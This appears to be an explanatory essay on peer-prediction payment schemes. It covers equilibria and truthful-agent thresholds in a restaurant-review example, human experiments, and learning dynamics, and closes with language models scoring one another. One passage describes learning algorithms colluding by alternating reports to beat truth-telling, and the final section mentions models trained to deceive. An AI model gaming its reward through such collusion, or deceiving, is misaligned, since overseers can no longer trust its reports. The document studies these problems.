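The equations hold only if Ann's and Bob's errors are independent, so they fail when both rely on the same cue. Suppose both report whether a restaurant has tablecloths, which good restaurants have 60% of the time and bad ones 40%. Bob then always agrees with Ann, and solving the equations gives the impossible probabilities x = 3 and y = −2. His score is 5, while an honest Bob would score 0.6.

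Goel and Faltings add that a small share of honest workers could replace spot checks if the designer scales up the rewards. This works for the difference payment when workers have no shared cue. Workers who all ignore the task earn nothing, so the chance of meeting an honest peer makes effort worthwhile once the payments are large enough. It doesn't work for the agreement payment, because the site can't tell which peers are truthful. With spot checks, the site can pay $20 only for matching a trusted report, but if it pays more for matching honest peers, it must also pay more for matching everyone else.

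## How likely must a truthful agent be?

A selfish diner who lies takes a risk if her peer may be a truthful agent. This can mean that the lie pays less than the truth would if everyone told it, or that the lie is no longer an equilibrium because a diner who gives it up alone earns more. The lower payment is enough on the second view, where the designer expects agents to compare equilibria and move together to the best one. On the third view, the lie must stop being an equilibrium.

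One truthful agent in a hundred can make swapping the labels pay less than the truth without stopping it from being an equilibrium. Suppose that under the agreement payment all selfish diners swap the labels, and one peer in a hundred is truthful. A selfish diner matches selfish peers with probability 0.68 and truthful ones with probability 0.32, so she averages $0.6764, less than the $0.68 she would average if everyone told the truth. But if she alone switches to the truth, she averages only $0.3236, so swapping remains a strict equilibrium.

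### Why a strict equilibrium survives a small truthful share

Take a strict equilibrium among selfish diners, and consider a diner who departs from it alone after a particular meal. If her peer is selfish, she loses some amount L on average. If he is truthful, she may gain some amount G. Departing does not pay as long as

(1 − ε) × L > ε × G, or ε < L / (L + G)

With few possible reports and fixed payments, an agent can deviate in only a few ways, and each has a fixed L above zero. The equilibrium therefore persists whenever the share of truthful agents is below some positive threshold.

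If all selfish diners always say "good" under the agreement payment, a diner who had a bad meal loses a dollar by saying "bad" when her peer is selfish, so L is 1. When her peer is truthful, she gains 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, which is G. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.735. If selfish diners instead swap the labels, L and G are both 0.36, and the threshold is 0.5.

Multiplying all the payments by the same number does not lower these thresholds, because L and G grow in the same proportion. A site that knows which reports are trusted can raise G alone. If one comparison in a hundred is with a trusted report, paying $275 for matching it and $1 for matching any other report is just enough to break the equilibrium in which diners always say "good".

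A tiny truthful share can remove an equilibrium only if L is zero or the diner can make it as small as she likes. L is zero when she loses nothing by departing from the equilibrium, as with diners who always say "good" under the difference payment. She can make L small if she can change her report by a tiny amount. Under Matsushima and Noda's squared-distance payment, a neighbor who moves a small distance d from a shared report x toward the truth loses 2d² if her peer is selfish and gains roughly 4(1 − x)d if he is truthful. Halving d halves the gain but quarters the loss, so a small enough step always raises her expected payment, a fact their theorem depends on.

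### The thresholds in the restaurant

The table applies both tests to the restaurant example. Truthful reporting earns 0.68 under the agreement payment and 0.18 under the difference payment, whatever the share of truthful agents.

| What selfish diners do | Average payment | Pays less than truth | Stops being an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement payment** | | | |
| Always say "good", or always "bad" | 1 − 0.5ε | Above ε = 0.64 | Above ε = 0.735 |
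| Swap the labels | 0.68 − 0.36ε | At any ε above 0 | Above ε = 0.5 |
| Say "good" after every good meal and some bad ones | 0.63 | Always | Above ε = 0.735 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | Always | At any ε above 0, but a nearby mixture lasts until 0.5 |
| **Difference payment** | | | |
| Always say "good", or always "bad" | 0 | Always | At any ε above 0, but a mixture that also pays 0 lasts until 0.5 |
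| Swap the labels | 0.18 × (1 − 2ε) | At any ε above 0 | Above ε = 0.5 |

If one peer in ten is truthful and the rest toss coins, a diner who had a good meal expects her peer to say "good" with probability 0.518, so she does better to say "good" than to toss a coin. But selfish diners can cancel out the truthful reports. If they say "good" after 44% of good meals and 56% of bad ones, diners as a whole say "good" half the time after either kind of meal, and no report earns more than 0.50. This balance is fragile, because if slightly fewer selfish diners lied, they would all earn the most by telling the truth.

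Selfish diners make a similar adjustment in the equilibrium where they say "good" after some bad meals. A diner is indifferent between the two reports after a bad meal only if diners as a whole say "good" after 26% of bad meals. Truthful agents never do, so selfish diners must say it after 29% of bad meals when ε is 0.1, and after all of them when ε reaches 0.735. At that point this equilibrium merges with the one in which they always say "good". Counting mirror images, the agreement payment has nine equilibria when ε is below 0.5, five when it is between 0.5 and 0.735, and only the truthful one above 0.735. Truth is then also a dominant strategy, because after a diner's bad meal the peer says "bad" more than half the time even if every selfish diner says "good".

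A threshold of 0.735 is far higher than a designer could reach with only occasional honest players. Putting Waggoner and Chen's trustworthy player in one game out of a thousand would lower the average payment for always saying "good" only from $1 to $0.9995. More accurate signals would help a little. If a second diner had the same kind of meal 95% of the time, always saying "good" would pay less than telling the truth once ε passed 0.1, but it would remain an equilibrium until ε reached 0.526. Even with perfect signals, more than half of all peers would have to be truthful to eliminate that equilibrium.

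Changing the payments doesn't help either, as long as the site compares each diner with one peer on one restaurant. Let u be what a diner gains by saying "good" instead of "bad" when her peer says "good", and v what she gains by saying "bad" instead of "good" when he says "bad". Always saying "good" remains an equilibrium up to a truthful share of u / (0.68(u + v)), and always saying "bad" up to v / (0.68(u + v)). These two shares add up to 1.47, so one of them is at least 0.735. If the site pays twice as much for matching on "bad", always saying "good" stops being an equilibrium at a truthful share of 0.49, but always saying "bad" remains one up to 0.98.

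A lie can also stop being an equilibrium while it still earns a higher average score than the truth. In Miller and colleagues' product example with the quadratic score, once the truthful share passes about 0.81, a disappointed customer among others who always say "good" does better to report her disappointment. But customers who all kept saying "good" would still average a higher score than truthful ones until the share reached about 0.93.

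The difference payment depends much more on how likely truthful agents are. A diner's average payment is now 0.18 × a × (ε + (1 − ε)b), where a and b measure how closely her reports and those of selfish peers follow their meals. If selfish peers always say "good", b is zero, and a diner who switches to the truth earns 0.18ε on average instead of nothing. When ε is 0.01, that is $0.0018, so if paying attention to the food takes a dollar's worth of effort, the site has to multiply the payments by 556 to make it worthwhile. Once everyone is truthful, each diner receives $100 on average for that effort, but owes the site $556 after 16% of her reviews. Goel and Faltings are right that scaling up rewards can make a few honest workers sufficient, but the average payment grows in proportion to 1/ε.

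### A claim that any chance is enough

Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, argue that their peer-prediction scheme needs no such threshold. They study networks that pay independent operators for services such as bandwidth or sensor data. One agent, the source, tells the network where her server is. Several observers use the server's reply time to estimate how far away it is. The source can delay replies to seem farther away but cannot speed them up. Truthful reporting can be a strict equilibrium only if no two locations could produce the same measurements, which in practice means the observers must surround every place where the server might be.

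The scheme pays observers for forecasting one another's measurements. Each observer also earns a bonus of 1 if all observers name the same location, and the source earns a bonus of 1 if they all name the location she gave. Milionis and colleagues state that truth is the only equilibrium if there is any positive probability that one observer is unconditionally honest. They attribute this to cross-examination, since a liar may be paired with the honest observer and lose money.

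The bonus provides a counterexample. Suppose the server is in Berlin, and the source and three observers report their measurements honestly but always name Paris as the location. Now suppose one particular observer is honest with probability 0.01 and then names Berlin. Each of the other two expects a bonus of 0.99 for naming Paris and nothing for naming Berlin, since the other one still names Paris. The source, too, can earn her bonus only by naming Paris. Naming Paris therefore remains an equilibrium. Even if everyone knew that the third observer was honest, the other two would only be indifferent between the two cities.

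The proof is wrong because it compares a liar's payment with what she would earn if everyone were truthful. Lying does pay less than that at any positive probability of an honest observer, since 0.99 is less than 1, but an equilibrium depends on what she would earn if she alone changed. Milionis and colleagues add that the network's organizer could run an honest observer herself and say so publicly. That would raise the probability to 1, but in a scheme with this bonus the selfish observers would still need to change their reports together.

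### How many trusted reports Jurca and Faltings needed

Jurca and Faltings (2005) had already asked, in *Enforcing Truthful Strategies in Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms*, how often a report must be scored against a trusted one to eliminate the lying equilibria. *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* gives the calculations. The site scores a report against a trusted one with probability q, and otherwise against another customer's. For a selfish customer, being scored against a trusted report is the same as meeting a truthful agent, so their values of q can be compared with ε.

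They study the method of Miller and colleagues and their own earlier scheme, which pays for a report only if the next report about the same service agrees with it. Their own scheme scales the payments so that the system breaks even, and the site doesn't need to know what customers believe. It suits services whose failures come in runs, such as a web server with hardware problems.

Jurca and Faltings define the smallest q that leaves truthful reporting as the only equilibrium, but find it very hard to compute in general. They settle for removing the equilibria that pay more than truthful reporting, on the grounds that rational agents will choose the equilibrium that pays best. This is the second view's assumption, and relying on it makes their figures lower bounds on the q needed by a designer who wants truthful reporting to be the only equilibrium.

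For their own scheme, they give the necessary q as (1 − m) / m, where m is the probability a customer assigns to the next one sharing her experience, taking whichever experience gives the larger value. In the restaurant this is 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47, lower than both thresholds above for always saying "good". The formula covers only the diner whose meal contradicts the constant report. If everyone always says "good", a diner who had a bad meal expects a payment of 1 − 0.68q, which falls below the 0.68 she would expect if everyone were truthful when q passes 0.47. A diner who had a good meal expects 1 − 0.32q, which is more than 0.68 for every q below 1. Averaged over both kinds of meal, the constant report pays more than universal truthfulness until q reaches 0.64, and nobody gains by abandoning it alone until q reaches 0.735.

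For the method of Miller and colleagues, they computed the shares numerically, assuming that customers misperceive the quality 10% of the time:

| Possible qualities | Trusted share needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.8 for most priors |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.68 to 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.40 to 0.81 |

The last three rows cover only priors that center on one of the qualities, and Jurca and Faltings lacked the computing time to go beyond six qualities. With two equally likely qualities and 10% noise, two customers have the same experience with probability 0.82, so always saying "good" stops being an equilibrium when the probability that an agent is truthful reaches 1 / 1.64 = 0.61, the lower end of Jurca and Faltings's range.

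The required share of trusted reports drops when one quality is almost certain. If nearly all services are good, always saying "bad" pays too little to compete with the truth, so the trusted reports only have to rule out always saying "good". Jurca and Faltings conclude that trusted reports are effective against a single lie but cannot eliminate all lies at once. The same conflict arises in the restaurant example when the site pays extra for matching on "bad".

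Although these shares are high, the site may need few trusted reports, because the method of Miller and colleagues lets it score many diners against the same one. If 100 diners review a restaurant and each must be scored against a trusted report with probability 0.74, one inspection is enough. The diners must then wait to be paid until all the reviews are in, and the inspection goes out of date if the restaurant changes. Miller and colleagues' own scheme scores each report against the next one, so it needs a new trusted report every time. The site can't reuse the reports of unidentified truthful agents, because it doesn't know which reports are theirs.

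Reuse also gives the site a reason to cheat. Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, points out that the site could buy a second trusted report and use whichever one leads to lower payments. He would limit the number of uses to the cost of a trusted report divided by the largest possible payment. If an inspection costs $50 and no diner can earn more than $1, the site may use each inspection up to 50 times, so a second inspection can never save more than it costs.

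Jurca also asks how large a group of liars a payment scheme can withstand if everyone else is honest. His setting is a web service whose clients use software to report on its quality. He expects some honest reports because studies find that some people always tell the truth, and because some clients won't know how to alter reporting software that is honest by default. He then raises the payments until a member of the lying group gains by leaving it. The others cannot punish her because they cannot detect that she has left.

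In the restaurant example, suppose the site wants the truth to be worth at least ten cents more than a lie. If everyone else is honest, it must pay $0.28 for a match. If a fifth of the diners always say "good", it must pay $1.14, and if a quarter do, $5.00. Above 26.5%, the truthful share is below 0.735 and no payment is large enough, because a higher payment increases the advantage of truth only when truth is already the better report.

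### When diners have had different meals

In Matsushima and Noda's theorem, every neighbor saw whether the restaurant opened, and reports on a continuous scale avoid these thresholds. But diners have different meals. Suppose the site uses the squared-distance payment and asks each diner for the probability that the restaurant is good. A truthful diner says 0.8 after a good meal and 0.2 after a bad one.

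A selfish diner does best to report the average that she expects from her peer. After a good meal, there is a 0.32 chance that his meal was bad. So even if she is sure that he is truthful, she expects

0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608

and she reports 0.608 instead of 0.8. Truth-telling by everyone is therefore not an equilibrium, however large the truthful share.

If some of her peers are selfish too, they shade their reports in the same way and she has to allow for that. Let s be what selfish diners report after a good meal and 1 − s what they report after a bad one. In equilibrium,

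s = 0.608ε + (1 − ε)(0.68s + 0.32(1 − s))

which gives s = (0.32 + 0.288ε) / (0.64 + 0.36ε).

| Truthful share ε | Selfish report after a good meal | After a bad meal | Gain over reporting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.000006 |
| 0.1 | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.434 | 0.009 |
| All others truthful | 0.608 | 0.392 | 0.023 |

When all diners are selfish, any shared number is an equilibrium. If the share of truthful diners is above zero, only the equilibrium in the table remains. The equilibrium is therefore still unique with noisy signals, but it is nearly uninformative when ε is small. A site could in principle read 0.502 as a good meal and 0.498 as a bad one, but it would be relying on differences of less than half a percentage point, reported by diners who gain six millionths of a dollar by getting them right.

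Matsushima and Noda's extension to witnesses who may have been away on Monday does not have this difficulty, because everyone who reports saw the same thing. For private signals they design a different scheme, in which each agent reports several numbers at once.

The site scores the first number by its squared distance from one half. It scores each later number by its squared distance from the peer's previous number, rounded to 1 if above one half, rounded to 0 if below, and left unchanged if exactly one half. The site takes a diner's last number to mean a good meal if it is above one half.

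Suppose again that a share ε of peers is truthful. After a good meal, the numbers develop as follows:

1. A selfish diner's first number is 0.5, since the site pays her for being close to one half. A truthful diner says 0.8, which the site rounds to 1.
2. A selfish diner knows that her peer's first number was 0.5 if he is selfish, and that the site has rounded it to 1 or 0 if he is truthful. She expects 0.5(1 − ε) + 0.68ε = 0.5 + 0.18ε, so with ε at 0.01 she says 0.5018.
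3. The site rounds her 0.5018 to 1, and it rounds a selfish peer's second number in the same way. She now expects a 1 with probability 0.68 and a 0 otherwise, so she says 0.68, and she repeats this in every later number.

Because rounding turns a slight lean into a full vote, only the second number depends on ε. Two steps are enough, whereas the neighbors' single report took 459 rounds of reasoning. Rounding also helps with doubts several levels up. In the example with neighbors of types A to D, A is honest and each selfish type sees a 1% chance of meeting the type one step closer to A. Under the original payment, the first moves of B, C and D were 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001. If they were diners with private signals, each would lean by 0.0018, B in her second number, C in her third and D in her fourth. The site only needs to ask for enough numbers to reach the last type.

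The incentive for the second number is still tiny. By saying 0.5018 instead of 0.5, a diner gains about three millionths of a dollar. If selfish diners ignore this gain and say 0.5, the site has nothing to round, and their later numbers stay close to one half too. Rounding also turns a careless 0.499 into a full vote for "bad". If diners all know that everyone is selfish, and know that the others know it, their only equilibrium is to say 0.5 throughout, so the site learns nothing but is not misled.

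The scheme also requires that, whichever signal an agent receives, a peer is more likely than not to have had the same one. The restaurant meets this condition, but Miller and colleagues' product does not. A disappointed customer of that product assigns probability 0.54 to another customer having been pleased, so her second number is slightly above one half, and the site records her as satisfied. Matsushima and Noda prove their result for two signals that meet the condition. They leave open whether squared-distance payments can work for private signals in general, and whether in that case it is still enough that the agents' selfishness is not common knowledge.

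## What people and learning algorithms settle on

Unless truthful agents are common, the outcome of most of these schemes depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. According to the first three views, agents should reach the truthful one because it stands out, because it pays best, or because a truthful peer might be present. Human experiments and models of learning provide some evidence on each view.

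### A game about Halloween candy

Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction scheme in *Trick or Treat* (2014). On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 1,988 people played 861 games. The players in each game play children who each get a candy from the same house. Half of all houses give out M&M's 20% of the time, the other half give them out 70% of the time, and the rest of the candy is gummy bears. Each child sees only their own candy and tells a clown which kind it is. The clown pays the children by comparing their claims.

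Players first had to pass a quiz on the rules. They could not talk to one another, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each earned $1 plus their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. The table shows four payment rules, each of which makes truthful reporting an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Truth pays | Everyone making the same claim pays | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in the truthful equilibrium |
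|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one peer, with more for M&M's (3 players) | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| Matching one peer, with the same for both (3 players) | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Comparison with three peers, unanimity not an equilibrium (4 players) | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% on three claims against one | None |
| Comparison with three peers, unanimity pays little (4 players) | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

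Gao and colleagues classified the players with a hidden Markov model, which infers each player's unseen strategy from the candies and the claims. A simpler rule that compares the claims with each equilibrium gave almost the same results.

Truthful reporting was not an obvious choice for these players. Under the first rule, 16% began with a truthful strategy. A third always reported M&M's, whatever they had received, and another third switched to doing so during the game. Under the second rule, 32% began by reporting truthfully, but nearly all who later stopped switched to gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In the exit survey, players said this was why they had coordinated on gummy bears.

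The other two rules follow Jurca and Faltings, who remove the constant equilibria or lower their pay. Both rules stopped players from all making the same claim, but no game reached the truthful equilibrium under either. Under the third rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they could not decide. Under the fourth, players would earn over three times as much by all telling the truth as by all making the same claim, which on the second view should have attracted them to the truth. But they did not settle on any equilibrium, and they earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they would have earned by all telling the truth.

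In a fifth treatment, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them told the truth throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under the first, third and fourth rules.

The experiment's design favors flat pay, partly because looking at a candy takes no effort. Grading an essay does, and a flat fee gives nobody a reason to make that effort. The people on flat pay also never saw others claim something different. Players in the other treatments met the same peers for 20 or 30 rounds, which gave them time to coordinate. Gao and colleagues suggest matching players with new peers in every round. The instructions also told players that they could claim either candy and that the clown could not check, which may have made lying seem like part of the game.

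In 37 games, a player lost their connection and the server reported truthfully in their place for the rest of the game. Gao and colleagues left these games out of their analysis, but the games came close to testing truthful agents by accident. In a three-player game, each remaining player then had an even chance of being scored against a truthful report. Always claiming M&M's would still have been an equilibrium under the first rule, because it remains one until 79% of peers are truthful.

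### Later tests with people

Lehmann finds the evidence on whether such schemes make people more truthful sparse and generally weak. In most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum, experimenters do not explain the payments and tell participants only that honest answers pay best, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. This method does have an effect. In Weaver and Prelec (2013), people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, and said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. A third group, told that honesty paid best, said they would donate 47%.

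That result would be the same without the payments. The assurance is also true only if other people are honest, and Lehmann mentions a study in which honest answers did not earn the most. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores but received no assurance. They said which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann treats this as weak evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people to report coin tosses and dice rolls, with extra pay for some outcomes. An assurance that honesty paid best reduced lying, but adding feedback on scores made little difference.

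Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants had to guess which of two boxes was the right one, and could do an unpaid task to draw a marble from that box as evidence. They did the task most often when their pay depended on the right answer, less often when they bet on other participants' answers, and least often for a flat fee. So payments that depend only on peers' answers can motivate effort, though less than payments that depend on the truth.

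Some tests used more realistic tasks. A variant of peer prediction slightly improved reports in a peer-graded class (Radanovic and colleagues, 2016) and among online workers who reported on themselves (Timko and colleagues, 2023). In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) report that peer prediction performed about as well on their polling platform as prediction markets, in which people bet on events. In a 2014 experiment by Faltings, Pu and Tran, workers did not seem to coordinate on an uninformative equilibrium, perhaps because coordinating was harder with many possible answers than with two kinds of candy.

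Two experiments scored people against others who had reason to be honest. Karger and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,284 people to receive a flat fee, a score against the actual outcome, or a payment for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the flat-fee group. Mandal and colleagues (2020) compared online workers' forecasts with forecasts from a tournament that rewarded accuracy. They found no significant difference between payment schemes, but the workers did worse than random guessing, so they may have had nothing useful to report.

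In both cases every reference report came from a group with an incentive to be accurate, so these experiments are closer to scoring against trusted reports than to a small chance of meeting a truthful agent. The experiment most similar to Matsushima and Noda's squared-distance payment is by Court and colleagues (2018), who paid people more if their forecast of a film's revenue was closer to the group's median. The forecasts were better than chance but less accurate than the same people's answers to other questions that were scored against real outcomes, though those questions may have been easier. None of these experiments used the squared-distance payment or varied the share of truthful peers, so they don't measure how selfish people respond to a small ε.

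### Are there people who tell the truth at a cost?

Many people give up money to be honest. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies with 44,390 people in 47 countries. Participants rolled a die, tossed a coin or made another random draw in private, then reported the result, earning more for some reports than for others. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but the researchers knew how often each result should occur, so they could measure lying in the group.

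Abeler and colleagues put all the reports on a scale from −1 for the worst-paid to +1 for the best-paid, on which honest reports would average 0. People who cared only about money would average 1, but the reports averaged 0.234. This average did not rise as the largest possible gain from lying increased from a few cents to $50, or as people repeated the task. Abeler and colleagues also found that when people reported many coin tosses, fewer than one in twenty always claimed the winning side.

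For a single coin toss, an average of 0.234 would mean that 62% of people claimed to have won. If nobody who won claimed to have lost, about 77% of the losers told the truth. That is more than the 73.5% of truthful agents needed to make truth the only equilibrium in the restaurant example under the agreement payment. But we cannot take a value of ε for peer prediction from these tasks. The pooled studies include only tasks in which nobody's pay depends on what others report, so an honest person loses a fixed sum and does not have to consider what her peers will do. Watching a coin land also takes no effort, unlike reading an essay. A person who would never lie about an essay's quality may still grade it without reading it.

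Honesty also depends on the situation. When Abeler and colleagues raised the chance of drawing the best-paid result from 10% to 60% in one of their own experiments, the share of people who lied to get it rose by almost 30 percentage points. People lied less when the experimenter could see what they had drawn. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. A false claim is less suspicious when the result is common, and the same may be true when everyone else is calling every meal good. The 15% to 20% of players who stayed truthful in the candy game may therefore be a better guide to such games than the 77%.

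Another experiment by Abeler and colleagues gives the third view more support. It shifted people's beliefs about how often others claimed the better-paid result by more than 20 percentage points, but people's own reports did not change. So honest people do not seem to start lying just because they think others do. In a game with peers, however, the lies of others also increase the payment people give up by being honest.

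Matsushima and Noda's theorem also depends on the kind of honesty, since its honest agents feel less guilt the closer a report is to the truth. Abeler and colleagues can reproduce their data with a model in which part of the aversion to lying is the same for every lie. A neighbor who feels only this fixed guilt has no reason to move from 0 to 0.01, since 0.01 is still a lie. She would report the truth if her guilt outweighed the penalty, and otherwise she would match her peers.

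### What the ESP Game collected

The ESP Game, in which two strangers label the same picture, succeeded with a rule that rewarded agreement, the kind that failed in the candy game. Its designers paired players at random from a larger pool for each picture and banned some words. Waggoner and Chen point out that random pairing leaves players with nothing to coordinate on except the picture. Strangers could not agree to type "horse" every time, whereas the candy players had up to 30 rounds with the same peers.

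Waggoner and Chen explain that, for any question with a single best answer given a person's beliefs, some payment for agreement has a strict equilibrium in which everyone gives the best answer according to their common knowledge. Players of such a game therefore have no reason to report what only some of them know. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably cannot identify the species. This limitation mattered little to the game's makers, who wanted ordinary words for ordinary pictures, but it would make the method a poor way to consult experts.

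Paying players for agreement can also lead them to an answer that they both know is wrong. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, 40 of 100 pictures show wolves and 60 show dogs. Ann recognizes every animal. Bob recognizes 25 of the dogs but cannot tell the other 35 from wolves, and Ann does not know which dogs he recognizes. Each earns a dollar if their labels match.

1. If Bob reports his best guess, he says "wolf" for the 75 pictures he is unsure of, since 40 of them are wolves.
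2. When Ann sees a dog, she expects Bob to say "wolf" in 35 cases out of 60, so she says "wolf" too.
3. Ann now says "wolf" for every picture, so Bob does best to say "wolf" even for the 25 dogs that he recognizes.

For those 25 pictures, both players know the animal is a dog, yet both say "wolf". Always saying "dog" would also be an equilibrium, and it is the better answer given only what is common knowledge, because most of the pictures show dogs. But players who start from honest guesses and reason about each other in this way do not reach that equilibrium.

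Waggoner and Chen prove that this problem does not arise if the question asks for an average and the payment falls with the squared distance between reports. Reasoning that starts from honest answers then always converges to the average implied by common knowledge. In the restaurant example, a diner who had a good meal would first say 0.8, then 0.608 once she allows for her peer's meal, then 0.539, then 0.514, approaching 0.5. The diners end up at 0.5 however good their meals were, because everyone knew before eating that the restaurant was as likely to be good as bad.

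### Populations that copy what pays

The candy players changed their strategies as they saw what others claimed. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016), modeled a large population that learns in this way. Agents meet in random groups, and those with poorly paid strategies gradually switch to better-paid ones. If xₖ is the share of agents using strategy k, it grows at the rate

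xₖ × (Uₖ − A)

where Uₖ is the average payment for strategy k against the current population and A is the average payment over all agents. The mixtures of strategies from which the whole population ends up truthful are the truthful equilibrium's **basin of attraction**. A larger basin makes truth more likely to emerge and to last.

Suppose a share t of diners tell the truth under the agreement payment and the rest always say "good". Truthful diners earn an average of 0.5 + 0.18t and the others earn 1 − 0.5t, so truth-telling spreads only if t starts above 0.735. This is also the share of permanently truthful agents needed to remove the "good" equilibrium. Under the first rule of the candy game, the threshold is 79%. Only 16% of players began truthfully, so this model predicts the move to M&M's.

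Under the difference payment, when a share t of diners is truthful, truthful diners earn 0.18t and diners who always say "good" earn nothing, so truth-telling spreads from any share above zero. It spreads slowly if few diners start out truthful, and going from 1% to 99% takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 99%. The model leaves out the effort of finding out the truth. If the effort of noticing her food is equivalent to losing $0.036 for each diner, truthful diners do worse than those who always say "good" when fewer than a fifth of diners are truthful, and truth-telling dies out.

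Jurca and Faltings choose payments that remove the constant equilibria, but a population can still settle very close to one. Their scheme pays a dollar for agreeing with exactly two of three peers and a cent for contradicting all three. The population can settle where about one diner in 300 always says "bad" to collect the cent and everyone else always says "good". Each diner then earns about a cent, compared with $0.33 if everyone told the truth, but nobody gains by being the first to change.

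Shnayder and colleagues also tested the schemes on realistic data. They used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to estimate how students' grades were related for 104 questions, with two to five possible grades. For each question and scheme, they started the population from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how often it ended up truthful. The agreement payment and the method of Miller and colleagues did badly. The extension of the difference payment that counts grades as agreeing if they often occur together was among the most reliable. Another scheme, which rewards a report for being more common among peers than in the population, did as well only when very many students graded each piece of work, and did worse with the more typical three graders.

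The estimates treat the students' grades as honest, although nobody rewarded the students for accuracy. Shnayder and colleagues also excluded relabelling strategies, such as swapping "good" and "bad", because they considered these unnatural.

### Algorithms that learn from their own rewards

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, include swapping and study what two algorithms, Alice and Bob, learn when they report on one task after another. Each has two possible signals. The payment is a version of the difference payment. Alice gains one dollar if her report matches Bob's on the current task and loses one dollar if it matches Bob's report on the previous task.

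Economists and computer scientists often assume that a sensible learner has **no regret**, meaning that in the long run it earns at least as much on average as it would have by sticking to any one strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that for every scheme whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret algorithms never settle on the truth. Under the difference payment, for example, Alice and Bob could both alternate between "good" and "bad" whatever their signals. Their reports would then always match on the current task and never match the previous one, so each would earn a full dollar per round, compared with $0.18 for telling the truth in the restaurant example. Any fixed strategy would earn Alice nothing on average against Bob's alternating reports, so she has no regret. Earlier proofs that truth pays best under the difference payment rule out this collusion by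 assuming that each agent uses the same strategy on every task.

Feng and colleagues then identify a family of algorithms that do better. At each step, the algorithm chooses between telling the truth, swapping the labels, always saying "good" and always saying "bad", based only on how much each option would have earned so far. It is more likely to choose options with higher totals, and as one option's lead grows, the probability of choosing it approaches 1. The convergence theorem also requires the probability of choosing anything else to shrink quickly enough. Multiplicative weights, a common algorithm that makes each option's probability proportional to an exponential function of its total, meets these conditions.

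If both agents use such algorithms and their signals are positively correlated, then with probability 1 they eventually settle on either both telling the truth or both swapping the labels. The proof uses two facts about the totals. First, if Alice always says "good", each payment is the change in whether Bob says "good" from one round to the next, so the changes cancel out and her total stays between −1 and 1. Second, truth-telling and swapping earn opposite amounts in each round, so at least one of them always has a total of zero or more, and Alice chooses that option at least a quarter of the time. If Alice leans towards truth while Bob leans towards swapping, both lose money and drift back. Once both lean the same way, each one's reports make the other's choice more profitable.

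This result doesn't require any truthful agents, but the algorithms also have no information about which label is which. In the restaurant example, good and bad meals are equally common, so the algorithms settle on truth or on swapping with probability one half each. Feng and colleagues count both as success, although the site could not tell here which one had occurred. Adding a few truthful peers could make truth the more likely outcome, though swapping would remain an equilibrium until half of all peers were truthful.

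The theorem covers two agents with two signals and an unlimited number of rounds, and does not specify how long convergence takes. Feng and colleagues' 800-round simulations do not test the theorem because the simulated signals did not meet its conditions. The measure of convergence also counted pairs in which both agents settled on always giving the same report.

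## What language models do when scored against one another

The learning algorithms that Feng and colleagues studied could settle on swapped labels as easily as on the truth, because they had no information about which label was which. Language models learn from human text, in which "good" usually means good, so they normally start out near truthful reporting. Training them towards higher peer scores might therefore keep honest models honest, and it might also restore honesty in a model that somebody has trained to deceive.

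### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu and colleagues adapt the method of Schoenebeck and Yu, in which a source earns the improvement that her report makes to an expert's forecast of a target's report. Here all three roles belong to language models. Several participant models answer the same question and take turns as source and target, while the expert is a separate model, often a much smaller one. It works as follows:

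1. The expert reads three earlier questions with the answers that the source and the target gave, under the names Alice and Bob.
2. It reads the new question and Alice's answer to it.
3. The program makes the expert write out Bob's actual answer, word for word, and records how probable the expert found it.
4. The program repeats this without showing the expert any of Alice's answers.

The source's score is the difference between the two results:

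log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

In the restaurant example, an expert who has not eaten there gives a probability of 0.5 that the target will say "good", and raises it to 0.68 if the source says "good". A truthful source then scores 0.066 on average, and a source who is the only one lying scores −0.205. Because the score needs only probabilities, it also works for free text. Most of the answers Qiu and colleagues scored were 300 to 1,000 words long.

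Their first theorem is that if all participants and experts share a prior, honest answers and forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. This is a weak form of the second view's requirement, since other equilibria, such as one with swapped labels, may give the same scores.

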